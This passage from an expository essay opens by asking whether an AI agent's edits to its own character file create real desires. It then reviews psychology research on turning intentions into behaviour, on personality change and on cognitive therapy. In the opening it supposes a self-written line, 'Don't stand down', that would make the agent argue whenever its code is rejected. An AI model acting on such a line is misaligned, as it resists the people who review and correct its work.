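A change in behavior after the edit doesn't show that the agent wanted anything new, since an actor given a rewritten script also behaves differently. On this view, the model's only relevant desire is to follow the text it is given. That desire comes from its training, and an edit to SOUL.md changes the text. Deleting the file would therefore remove the supposed new desire.

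But SEAN's desires were also statements in a file, separate from the short Lisp program that ran SEAN, and SEAN could lose one just as easily. If the agent includes both the model and its files, a line such as "Don't stand down" can function as one of Doyle's policies by giving the agent a reason to argue whenever someone rejects its code. If the agent is only the model, that line is an outside instruction, even if the model wrote it earlier.

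Unlike SEAN's interpreter, which favored no desires over others, a language model has strong tendencies from training. When a ruthless character in the water simulation adds a kinder boundary, the model may be reverting to its usual behavior. These tendencies may also override a new line in a character file.

An agent's actions would be better evidence than its wording that a line in its profile had become something like a desire. Such a line should affect choices it doesn't mention, and the agent should keep following it even when that puts it at a disadvantage. The simulation recorded actions as well as profiles, so researchers could start by checking whether Seraveth chose to wait less often after it promised not to call inaction a strategy.

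## How people get from an intention to change to changed behaviour

People often decide to change and then carry on as before, whereas an edit to an agent's character file takes effect the next time the agent reads it. Psychologists have studied both what makes people want to change and what happens after they decide to.

### Falling short of a standard

In 1987 the psychologist E. Tory Higgins proposed that people compare the traits they think they have (the actual self) with the traits they hope to have (the ideal self) and the traits they think it is their duty to have (the ought self). A woman might hope to be a novelist and also believe that she ought to visit her father every week. According to Higgins's self-discrepancy theory, she will feel disappointed and sad if she doesn't write, but guilty and anxious if she doesn't visit him. She can also compare herself with someone else's standard,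 such as the kind of daughter her father hoped for.

Higgins measured these gaps by asking people to list the traits of each self, then subtracting the number of matches from the number of mismatches. If a man's ideal self is confident, fit, generous and patient, and he sees himself as shy, unfit, generous and patient, his score is 2 − 2 = 0. If he then decides that he is impatient too, it rises to 3 − 1 = 2. People with larger gaps tend to be sadder and more anxious. The claim that each gap produces its own emotion has less support. In 1998, for example, June Tangney and colleagues reported that all the gaps they measured were associated with a tendency to feel shame.

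These gaps are mismatches between a person and their standards, like the one Doyle's unhappy singer has. The theory predicts how a gap will feel, but not what the person will do about it. The woman could start writing, give up her hope of being a novelist, or just avoid bookshops.

### Changing an opinion to fit an action

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts, a state he called cognitive dissonance, and try to reduce it. Two years later, he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received $20 did. Festinger argued that $1, unlike $20, was too little to justify the lie, so the students who received it reduced the conflict by deciding that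 they had enjoyed the tasks.

Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, published by a network that promotes reproducible research, describes how Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and others came to see choice as necessary for the effect. A student who freely agrees to argue for something she opposes can't blame the experimenter, so she should change her opinion more than a student who was told to do it.

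This differs from Doyle's sequence because the student never forms an intention to change her mind. She can't undo the essay, so her opinion shifts to fit it, and she may not notice the change.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the prediction about choice with 4,898 students from 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the study on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and reported a very large effect. In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in the students' own tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group was given the same task but reminded that they could refuse. A third group could also refuse, and suggested other policies for a future committee to look at. Everyone then rated the rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly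 agree), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

The researchers excluded students who had guessed the purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the next year, along with one laboratory where too many refused to write. That left 3,822:

| Group | Students | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the rise afterwards | Change since the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
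| Argued for the rise, with a reminder | 1,448 | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the rise, without a reminder | 1,343 | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, with a reminder | 1,031 | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Psychologists often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For the two groups that argued for the rise:

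d = (2.60 − 2.66) / 1.95 = −0.03

Arguing for the rise made students slightly more favourable to it than writing about other policies (d = 0.26). Dissonance might explain this, but the students could also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Those who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted, as Festinger would have predicted. But in the group with the reminder, the most conflicted students were the least favourable to the rise afterwards. This may only mean that the strongest opponents of the rise found the essay hardest to write.

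Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, replied that students without the reminder had still felt moderately free, so both groups might have experienced dissonance. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data according to how free each student had felt in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024). Students who argued for the rise moved towards supporting it only if they reported high freedom of choice.

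Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as supporting the theory. They also noted that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who cares a lot about fees may both feel less free while arguing for higher ones and be less likely to change her mind. The Harmon-Joneses had also suggested that a short, unrelated task before the essay could have weakened the effect. The team replied that, if so, dissonance would be absent from most of daily life, because people have nearly always just been doing something else.

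The older evidence is weak too. Sleegers and colleagues examined more than a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, which averaged about 17 people per group. With two groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so researchers would either miss a smaller effect or overestimate it. The team doesn't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. But any effect of free choice in this experiment is probably no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

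### From intending to doing

A person who has decided to change has an intention, which Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation Intentions*, describes as an instruction people give themselves that marks the end of deliberation. Psychologists measure intentions by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise this week". In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined the results of several meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, and found a correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and what they later did. Intentions therefore accounted for 0.53², or 28%, of the variation in behaviour. Some of this correlation must come from people who intend to do what they already do, such as someone who runs every morning, says she intends to run tomorrow, and probably will.

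Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 to find out whether changing people's intentions also changes their behaviour. Each experiment had strengthened people's intentions compared with those of a control group. The average effect was d = 0.66 on intentions but only d = 0.36 on behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. Behaviour changed less when people had little control over it or when it was likely to be habitual.

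Even 0.36 may overstate how much the intentions changed behaviour, because a course that makes people want to exercise may also teach them how, or introduce them to someone to exercise with. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn found that only about half of the people who intended to exercise did so.

A person who intends to change may forget the intention, miss a good moment to act on it, or want something else more when the moment comes. SEAN would have fewer ways to fail, because its cycle repeatedly checks its list of intentions for one it can act on.

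### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer suggested that people should decide in advance when, where and how they will act. "I want to eat more fruit" is a goal intention. "If I am in the canteen at lunchtime, I will take an apple" is an implementation intention. This kind of plan should help for two reasons. The person is more likely to notice a situation they have chosen in advance, and because they have already linked it to a response, they can act at once without deliberating again. The plan works somewhat like a habit, but without the many repetitions a habit usually takes to form.

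In 2002 Sarah Milne, Sheena Orbell and Sheeran asked 248 students to exercise at least once in the following week. Some read material about exercise and heart disease, which strengthened their intentions. Some of these also wrote down when and where they would exercise:

| What the students received | Reported exercising |
|---|---|
| No health material and no plan | 38% |
| Health material | 35% |
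| Health material and a plan | 91% |

The health material changed students' intentions but not their behaviour, whereas the plan had a very large effect on their behaviour. However, the students reported their own exercise and only had to complete one session.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found an average effect of d = 0.65. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans helped more if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people were highly motivated to reach the goal. The "if" could be a time and place, or a point in a task. The "then" could be an outward action or something internal, such as ignoring a distraction or saying something to oneself.

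Large trials outside the laboratory suggest that asking people to plan has a modest effect. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported on a company that sent its employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder were vaccinated, and the rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose reminder also asked them to write down a date and time. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported a trial with 877 gym members. Those who chose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks came no more often than those who recorded their past exercise instead. Employees needed only one vaccination, while gym members had to act on their plans repeatedly.

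### Stages of change

James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente, who studied people giving up smoking, described change as a series of stages. Their theory, the transtheoretical model, became one of the best known in health psychology. For smoking, the stages are usually:

1. Precontemplation: the smoker doesn't intend to stop in the next six months.
2. Contemplation: the smoker intends to stop within six months.
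3. Preparation: the smoker intends to stop within 30 days and has gone at least a day without smoking in the past year.
4. Action: the person stopped less than six months ago.
5. Maintenance: the person stopped more than six months ago.

People can relapse and return to an earlier stage. The practical advice is to match help to the stage, for instance by giving someone in precontemplation reasons to stop and someone in preparation a plan.

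Robert West, a psychologist who studies addiction, argued in 2005 that the lines between the stages are arbitrary. Someone who intends to stop smoking in 29 days can be in a different stage from someone who intends to stop in 31, though nobody would expect them to differ much. The preparation stage also, oddly, requires an attempt to stop in the past year, so a woman who has smoked for twenty years without a break and intends to stop tomorrow is only in contemplation.

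Many smokers also seem to skip the middle stages. West and Taj Sohal surveyed about 1,900 smokers and former smokers in England and reported in 2006 that nearly half had made their latest attempt to stop without planning it. Among attempts begun at least six months before the survey, 65% of the unplanned ones had lasted at least six months, compared with 42% of the planned ones. Part of this difference could be due to memory, since people may forget an impulsive attempt that lasted only an afternoon. But if nearly half of all attempts are unplanned, preparation can't be a step everyone has to take.

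Neil Weinstein, Alexander Rothman and Stephen Sutton proposed a more direct test in 1998. If the stages are distinct, help designed for a person's current stage should work better than help designed for a different one. Trials have given little evidence of this. A 2010 review by Kate Cahill and colleagues found four trials that compared the same programme for smokers with and without matching to stages, and matching brought no clear advantage. The stages may still be a useful way to describe how ready people are to change, but there is little evidence that people pass through five distinct states that each need different treatment.

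### Simulating a lapse

According to West's PRIME theory of motivation (plans, responses, impulses, motives and evaluations), people act on what they want or need most at each moment. A belief that smoking is bad, or a plan to stop, affects behaviour only if it produces a strong enough want at the time. Ron Borland's CEOS theory (context, executive and operational systems) similarly separates an executive system, which sets goals and can imagine the future, from an operational system, which responds to present needs and produces all behaviour. The executive system therefore has to get the operational system to act.

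*Modelling Behaviour Change using Cognitive Agent Simulations* (Kennedy, 2021) proposed building these theories into artificial agents. In one example, Tom has stopped smoking but has just had a row with a colleague. Two processes compete in him. In the first, his bad mood makes him think of a cigarette, he judges that it would be calming, and he forms a plan to smoke. In the second, he evaluates smoking as a failure and tries to prevent it. Tom resists if the second process has more "affective force", meaning that it pushes him more strongly towards action. In another example, Jane is cutting down on sugar when a colleague brings in a birthday cake. She wants to be friendly, so she joins the party but brings some fruit for herself.

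Kennedy's agent would also monitor its own reasoning by recording what it attended to, how it evaluated each option and why it chose one. If "a cigarette would be good" appeared in the record, the agent would notice that this desire conflicted with its goal and discard it. Kennedy contrasts this with repairing beliefs, where the agent has to change an existing belief if a new observation conflicts with it. Discarding conflicting desires would protect Tom from his craving, but an agent that always did this could never learn from a new desire that its goal was a mistake. If Jane became ill and badly needed sugar, for example, the rule would make her discard her wish for cake even though her goal was now wrong.

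Kennedy worked out the two scenarios on paper and did not report results from a running agent. She was still investigating a simpler prototype that would tidy a room. If it found the bookshelves broken, it would be inclined to give up, but would then stack the books on a table instead. Early versions would choose such countermeasures from a list that a programmer had written. She also left open how to calculate affective force, though she mentions the option of giving each reason a weight and adding up the weights on each side. If calming down counts for 5 and keeping a commitment counts for 4, Tom smokes. But the programmer would have chosen those numbers, so she couldn't use the simulation to explain why some people's resolve survives a bad day when others' doesn't.

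### Whether missing policies explain the difficulty

Doyle suggested that new positions often don't last because people adopt the belief without the policies that would put it into effect. He offered no evidence for this.

Research on if-then plans supports part of this. "If I am in the canteen at lunchtime, I will take an apple" has the same form as Doyle's example of a policy, to visit George whenever he is in New York. In the exercise experiment, strengthening students' intentions changed their behaviour only when they also had a plan. A simple conditional rule seems to have supplied the missing link between the new attitude and the behaviour. But SEAN still weighs its policy against other reasons, whereas an if-then plan is supposed to save the person from weighing reasons again. The if-then plan is closer to Doyle's advice to settle a recurring question once and replace the old arguments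 with a single policy.

But these experiments mostly concern goals, and Doyle was writing about beliefs. Someone who comes to believe that meat production harms the climate has to apply that belief in the supermarket, at a friend's wedding and perhaps when voting. A plan for lunch in the canteen covers only one such situation. To test Doyle's suggestion directly, researchers could persuade people of something new, help half of them work out what it implies for a range of ordinary decisions, and check months later whether each group still held the belief and acted on it. Both checks matter because people may give up a belief or keep it without acting on it, and the experiments on plans mainly address the second problem.

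The suggestion also leaves out competing desires. Tom already has a policy against smoking, but he struggles because he wants a cigarette. The 2024 finding that plans work better for highly motivated people suggests that a policy can't replace wanting to change. Even when a plan helps, the lack of one may not have been the original problem. For example, an alarm clock will get a tired man to work on time even if he is tired because he goes to bed too late.

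Smokers who stop without planning look like a counterexample, because they adopt a new position immediately and often keep it. Doyle could reply that stopping completely takes only one policy, never to smoke, which applies in every situation and needs no interpretation. Eating a healthier diet takes dozens of policies, because people can't just stop eating. On this view, a position should be easier to keep when a single rule covers it. West's theory could also explain their success, because a person who thinks of himself as a non-smoker gains a new source of wants, which may be strong enough to override a craving. Both explanations could be true, and the survey can't distinguish them, because someone who decides never to smoke again has usually also started to call himself a non-smoker.

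## Trials in which people try to change their personality or beliefs

An if-then plan can get someone to a gym or a vaccination clinic, but many people want to change something broader, such as how anxious or sociable they are. Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 85% to 95% of people say on questionnaires that they want to increase on each of these. But when researchers ask more openly whether people would like to change anything about their personality, only about two-thirds mention something.

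### Vague goals and concrete plans

Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley's *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two experiments, with 135 and 151 students, on whether people who want to change their personality traits do so. The students rated their own traits every week for 16 weeks. Those who wanted to increase a trait at the start tended to report modest increases in that trait and in the matching daily behaviour.

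This doesn't show that wanting to change caused the change. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggested that something else, such as peer pressure, might cause both. Wishes don't always predict change either. Hudson and colleagues cite a study by Oliver Robinson and others in which people's wishes made no difference over a year. Lücke, Quintus and colleagues, in *You can’t always get what you want*, call the earlier evidence mixed.

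Hudson and Fraley also randomly assigned some of the students to set weekly goals. In the first experiment, according to the blog Good Medicine (2015), these students had to "list 3 ways that you can try to attain the changes you desire". A week later they rated their success from 0% to 100%. They did no better than the control group, perhaps because many of the goals were as vague as "be more social". In the second experiment the students learned to write specific if-then plans, and their extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability increased more than the control group's.

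Concrete plans probably explain the difference, since they had already worked for exercise. But Hudson and Fraley tested the two kinds of goal only in separate experiments. They also stopped measuring after 16 weeks, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

### Accepting a task and doing it

In their 2018 study, Hudson and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves. They asked 377 students on personality psychology courses to choose which traits to work on during a 15-week semester. A website then offered each student small "challenges" for those traits. One extraversion challenge was to say hello to someone new, and a harder one was to ask that person two questions. An easy conscientiousness challenge was to tidy the app icons on one's phone. The students accepted up to four challenges a week, and a week later reported how often they had completed each one. So the students formed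 the intention to change, but the researchers wrote most of the plan.

Students who completed more challenges increased more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. For extraversion, the published figures give roughly this monthly change, in standard deviations, for a student who completed n extraversion challenges over the semester:

change per month = −0.04 + 0.003n

A student who completed 30 challenges, or two a week, would gain 0.05 a month and 0.17 over the semester, enough to move from the middle of the group to above about 57% of it. The average student working on extraversion completed only about 16 challenges and, by the same formula, would hardly have changed.

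Accepting more challenges did not help unless students completed them. Among students who completed equal numbers, those who had accepted more tended to decline in the trait they were trying to increase. Hudson and colleagues suggest that a student who keeps failing to talk to strangers may conclude that she is shyer than she thought, or that announcing a goal may feel like progress and make her less motivated to pursue it.

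The evidence that unfulfilled plans backfire is weaker than the evidence that completed tasks help. Students had to accept a challenge before they could complete it, so the numbers of accepted and completed challenges were highly correlated (0.83 to 0.94 across traits). The analysis therefore relies on the few students who accepted many challenges but completed few. When the researchers analyzed accepted challenges alone, students who accepted more extraversion challenges became slightly more extraverted.

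The study also lacked random assignment, as the psychology writer Christian Jarrett pointed out. A student who was already becoming more outgoing, perhaps because she had moved in with sociable people, would find it easier to introduce herself to strangers. Of the 377 students who began the study, only 115 provided data in the fifteenth round.

### What friends and family noticed

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger trial with random assignment. Its 1,523 participants each chose a trait to increase or decrease and used a smartphone coaching app for three months. People on the waiting list received the app after one month, so the two groups can be compared only over that month. During it, the people who had started immediately changed more.

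The researchers also asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the participants. The table gives the change over the three months in standard deviations:

| Goal | Participants' own ratings | Ratings by people who knew them |
|---|---|---|
| Increase on a trait | +0.52 | +0.35 |
| Decrease on a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not statistically significant) |

The changes in both kinds of rating lasted at least three months after the programme ended. The changes in the right-hand column may be smaller because participants exaggerated their progress. They could also be smaller because many of the participants who wanted to reduce a trait wanted to be less neurotic, and worry is hard for other people to see. For example, a husband may notice that his wife now talks to the neighbours but not that she has stopped lying awake at night.

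The waiting list lasted a month, so the figures for three months and later have no randomised comparison. Some people might have improved anyway. For example, people who sign up during an unusually bad spell tend to return to normal without help. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a later analysis of the same data, found that people on the waiting list did not drift towards their goals, which is somewhat reassuring.

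### A year later

Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger*, adults, followed people for longer. Their programme consisted of eight weekly two-hour meetings in small groups. The first four dealt mainly with stress and emotions, and the last four with social skills. Participants also had daily exercises and a "training buddy". The 165 who completed the programme were aged 19 to 78. They rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 5:

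| Trait and age group | Before | After 8 weeks | 3 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, younger | 2.86 | 3.22 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Emotional stability, older | 2.85 | 3.28 | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| Extraversion, younger | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Extraversion, older | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 3.29 |

The gain in emotional stability was about 0.65 standard deviations, and it was still there a year later. In extraversion, the older group had on average lost half of its gain after a year and the younger group about two-thirds, which doesn't fit Küchler and colleagues' description of the changes in general as largely lasting. Only 100 people answered the final questionnaire, and the follow-up had no control group, although the programme began as a randomised trial.

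Extraversion also rose more in the first four weeks than in the last four, when the meetings were supposed to target it. The social exercises therefore may not have caused the increase. Meeting the same small group every week might have been enough to cause it, which would also explain why much of the gain disappeared once the meetings stopped.

The gain in emotional stability was larger than usual for such programmes, while the gain in extraversion was typical. In 2024 Peter Haehner, Amanda Wright and Wiebke Bleidorn published a systematic review of research on deliberate personality change. Küchler and colleagues quote its average effects as 0.33 standard deviations for emotional stability, about half of their own result, and 0.38 for extraversion. They also cite its conclusion that wanting to change is often not enough without a programme.

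### A changed trait or a changed answer

Nearly all of these results come from questionnaires. Someone who has spent three months trying to become more outgoing may want to believe that it worked, or may give the answer that the researchers seem to hope for. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?*, a set of three studies with 2,094 participants, used a waiting-list control group to account for such effects. This doesn't remove the problem, because people on a waiting list know that they haven't started yet and have little reason to expect a change.

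A better comparison group would get a programme that looks equally promising but shouldn't affect the trait. Hudson and colleagues suggest using "placebo challenges" for this. In *Volitional Personality Development*, a review by 22 researchers, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) also prioritise trials with an active comparison group.

Some of the existing findings are hard to explain by expectations alone. In the 2018 study, students who completed more openness challenges, such as photographing things they found beautiful, rated themselves as slightly less open over time. If doing the tasks just made students believe the tasks worked, their openness ratings should have risen too. Completing extraversion challenges predicted a change in extraversion but in none of the other four traits, so the students weren't just feeling better about themselves generally. However, Hudson and colleagues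 accept that a student who succeeded at the tasks might wrongly infer that her personality had changed.

Küchler and colleagues tried to avoid relying on self-report by using the Implicit Association Test. In this test people sort words as fast as they can, sometimes using the same key for "me" and "calm" and sometimes for "me" and "anxious". Someone who associates themselves with calmness should be faster with the first pairing. Participants' test scores for extraversion rose during the programme, but their scores for emotional stability did not, even though they reported a larger change in that trait. They may have come to describe themselves as calmer without a matching change in their automatic associations, or the test may have been too crude to detect the change, since it was less reliable for emotional stability than for extraversion.

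Another objection is that these programmes may change behaviour without changing a trait. A student who introduces herself to someone new every week will accurately rate herself as more outgoing, but she may stop as soon as the semester ends. Hudson and colleagues think that behaviour can turn into a trait if people keep it up until it becomes automatic. Researchers could check whether this has happened with something like Koch's transfer test, by looking at situations the tasks never covered. If a man who tidied his phone for course credit also pays his bills on time a year later, it is reasonable to say he has become more conscientious.

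Asselmann and colleagues call for direct measures of behaviour and longer follow-ups, which would help settle this. They also propose trying to change people's skills and flexibility as well as their traits. For example, a quiet person may only want to be able to talk to strangers at a wedding, and could learn to do this while remaining quiet the rest of the time.

The participants were also unusually willing. Küchler and colleagues screened 1,019 people, of whom 203 enrolled. Participants had to pay up to €80 in advance, although they could get back more than that by attending the meetings and completing all the questionnaires. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an employer sent its staff on such a course. The participants' willingness matters less when asking whether people can change themselves on purpose, because that question is about people who want to change.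 Random assignment also helps, because everyone in both groups had volunteered.

Personality may also change during psychotherapy, even when that is not the aim. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies in which neuroticism fell and extraversion rose during treatment for mental health problems. Hudson and colleagues warn that some of this change may be an illusion. Depressed people may report being less sociable than they were before they fell ill, so their extraversion scores could rise after treatment just because they have recovered.

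### The singer's inference

Many therapists who treat depression work on what their patients believe. They look for inferences like that of Doyle's unhappy singer, who thinks "I'm a terrible person because I'm an incompetent singer". Doyle took the idea from self-help books, which he summarised as claiming that people often make themselves unhappy by drawing unnecessary conclusions. He treated the problem as a mismatch between the singer's actual and intended beliefs. The singer should catch himself making the inference and practise making others instead.

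The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck had developed a treatment along similar lines in the 1960s, which he called cognitive therapy. He noticed that depressed patients had brief, bleak thoughts that came to mind without effort and that they rarely questioned. With the singer, a therapist might proceed like this:

1. **Notice the thought.** The singer keeps a written record of moments when his mood drops. After singing at a party, he writes down "I'm a terrible person", notes that he feels ashamed, and rates how strongly he believes the thought, say 80%.
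2. **Test it.** He lists the evidence on each side. He did sing flat, and two people winced. But the host has invited him back, and he has a tone-deaf friend whom he considers a good person. He may also try an experiment. If he predicts that people will avoid him after hearing him sing, he can sing again and count how many do.
3. **Replace it.** He writes down a conclusion that fits the evidence better, such as "I sing badly, and people like me anyway". Then he rates his belief in the original thought again. If it has dropped only to 70%, he and the therapist look for what is still supporting it.

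The second step is the main difference from Doyle's policy B6, which favours the happier outlook whenever the same facts could support it. A therapist would ask which conclusion the facts support best. If the singer felt terrible because he had mocked another singer until she left the choir, his record would contain evidence against him, and he would do better to apologise than to look for a more cheerful interpretation. In Hieronymi's terms, the therapist relies on evaluative control, because the singer changes his belief by deciding whether it is true.

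Correcting one thought may not help for long. If the singer also believes, as a general rule, that he is worthless unless he does everything well, he will draw the same conclusion next week about his cooking. Cognitive therapists therefore also try to identify and revise such rules, along with the core beliefs beneath them, such as "I am worthless". Doyle made a similar point about SEAN, which has to change the attitudes underlying a belief as well as the belief itself.

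### Whether changing the belief does the work

Cognitive therapy is now usually part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which adds exercises in changing what patients do. In 2023 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 409 trials of CBT for depression, with 52,702 patients. On average, patients given CBT ended up 0.79 standard deviations less depressed than those on waiting lists, in usual care or in similar comparison conditions. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average treated patient ended up less depressed than about 79% of the comparison group. The benefit was still detectable six to twelve months later.

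This shows that the treatment helps, but not which part of it does. Many other psychotherapies pay much less attention to testing beliefs, yet CBT's advantage over other psychotherapies was only 0.06 standard deviations, and it disappeared in most of the researchers' further checks.

Neil Jacobson and colleagues had examined the parts separately in 1996. They randomly assigned about 150 adults with major depression to one of three treatments, each lasting up to 20 sessions:

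- Behavioural activation, in which patients planned and carried out activities that might give them pleasure or a sense of achievement, and worked on practical problems.
- Behavioural activation plus work on automatic thoughts, as in the singer's written record.
- The full cognitive therapy, which included both of these and work on core beliefs.

The same therapists provided all three treatments and expected the full version to work best. It didn't do detectably better than behavioural activation alone, either at the end of treatment or six months later. A follow-up in 1998 found no difference in relapse over two years.

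With around 50 patients in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from working on beliefs. But David Richards and colleagues reported a similar result in 2016 from a trial in England with 440 depressed adults. A year after the trial began, patients given behavioural activation and patients given CBT both averaged 8.4 on a 27-point scale of symptoms. The margin of error allowed for a difference of about 1.5 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The therapists who gave behavioural activation had much less training than those who gave CBT.

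Most depressed patients, then, can apparently recover without examining and arguing with their beliefs. This casts some doubt on the theory behind cognitive therapy, particularly its claim that core beliefs have to change before improvement can last. The singer might do as well if his therapist never mentioned his inference and instead got him to go hiking with friends on Saturdays.

His belief may still have to change. In Jacobson's trial, negative thinking decreased about as much with behavioural activation as with the full treatment. A man who believes that he is terrible company and then spends four enjoyable Saturdays with friends has new evidence about himself, even if he never writes it down. He would have changed his belief indirectly, just as someone can come to believe that the lights are on by switching them on. The difference is that he needn't have intended to change it. The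 trial is therefore better evidence that people don't need to change their beliefs deliberately than that their beliefs don't need to change.

The belief might also change only because the depression has lifted, since people in a good mood tend to judge themselves less harshly. In 1999 Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis studied 61 patients in CBT and found that 39% had improved suddenly between one session and the next. Recordings showed that these patients had revised more of their beliefs in the session just before the improvement than in an earlier session. This suggests that a change of belief sometimes comes first and may help to cause recovery. But the study didn't randomly assign when patients changed their beliefs, and a patient who is already starting to feel better may find it easier to give up a harsh belief about himself.
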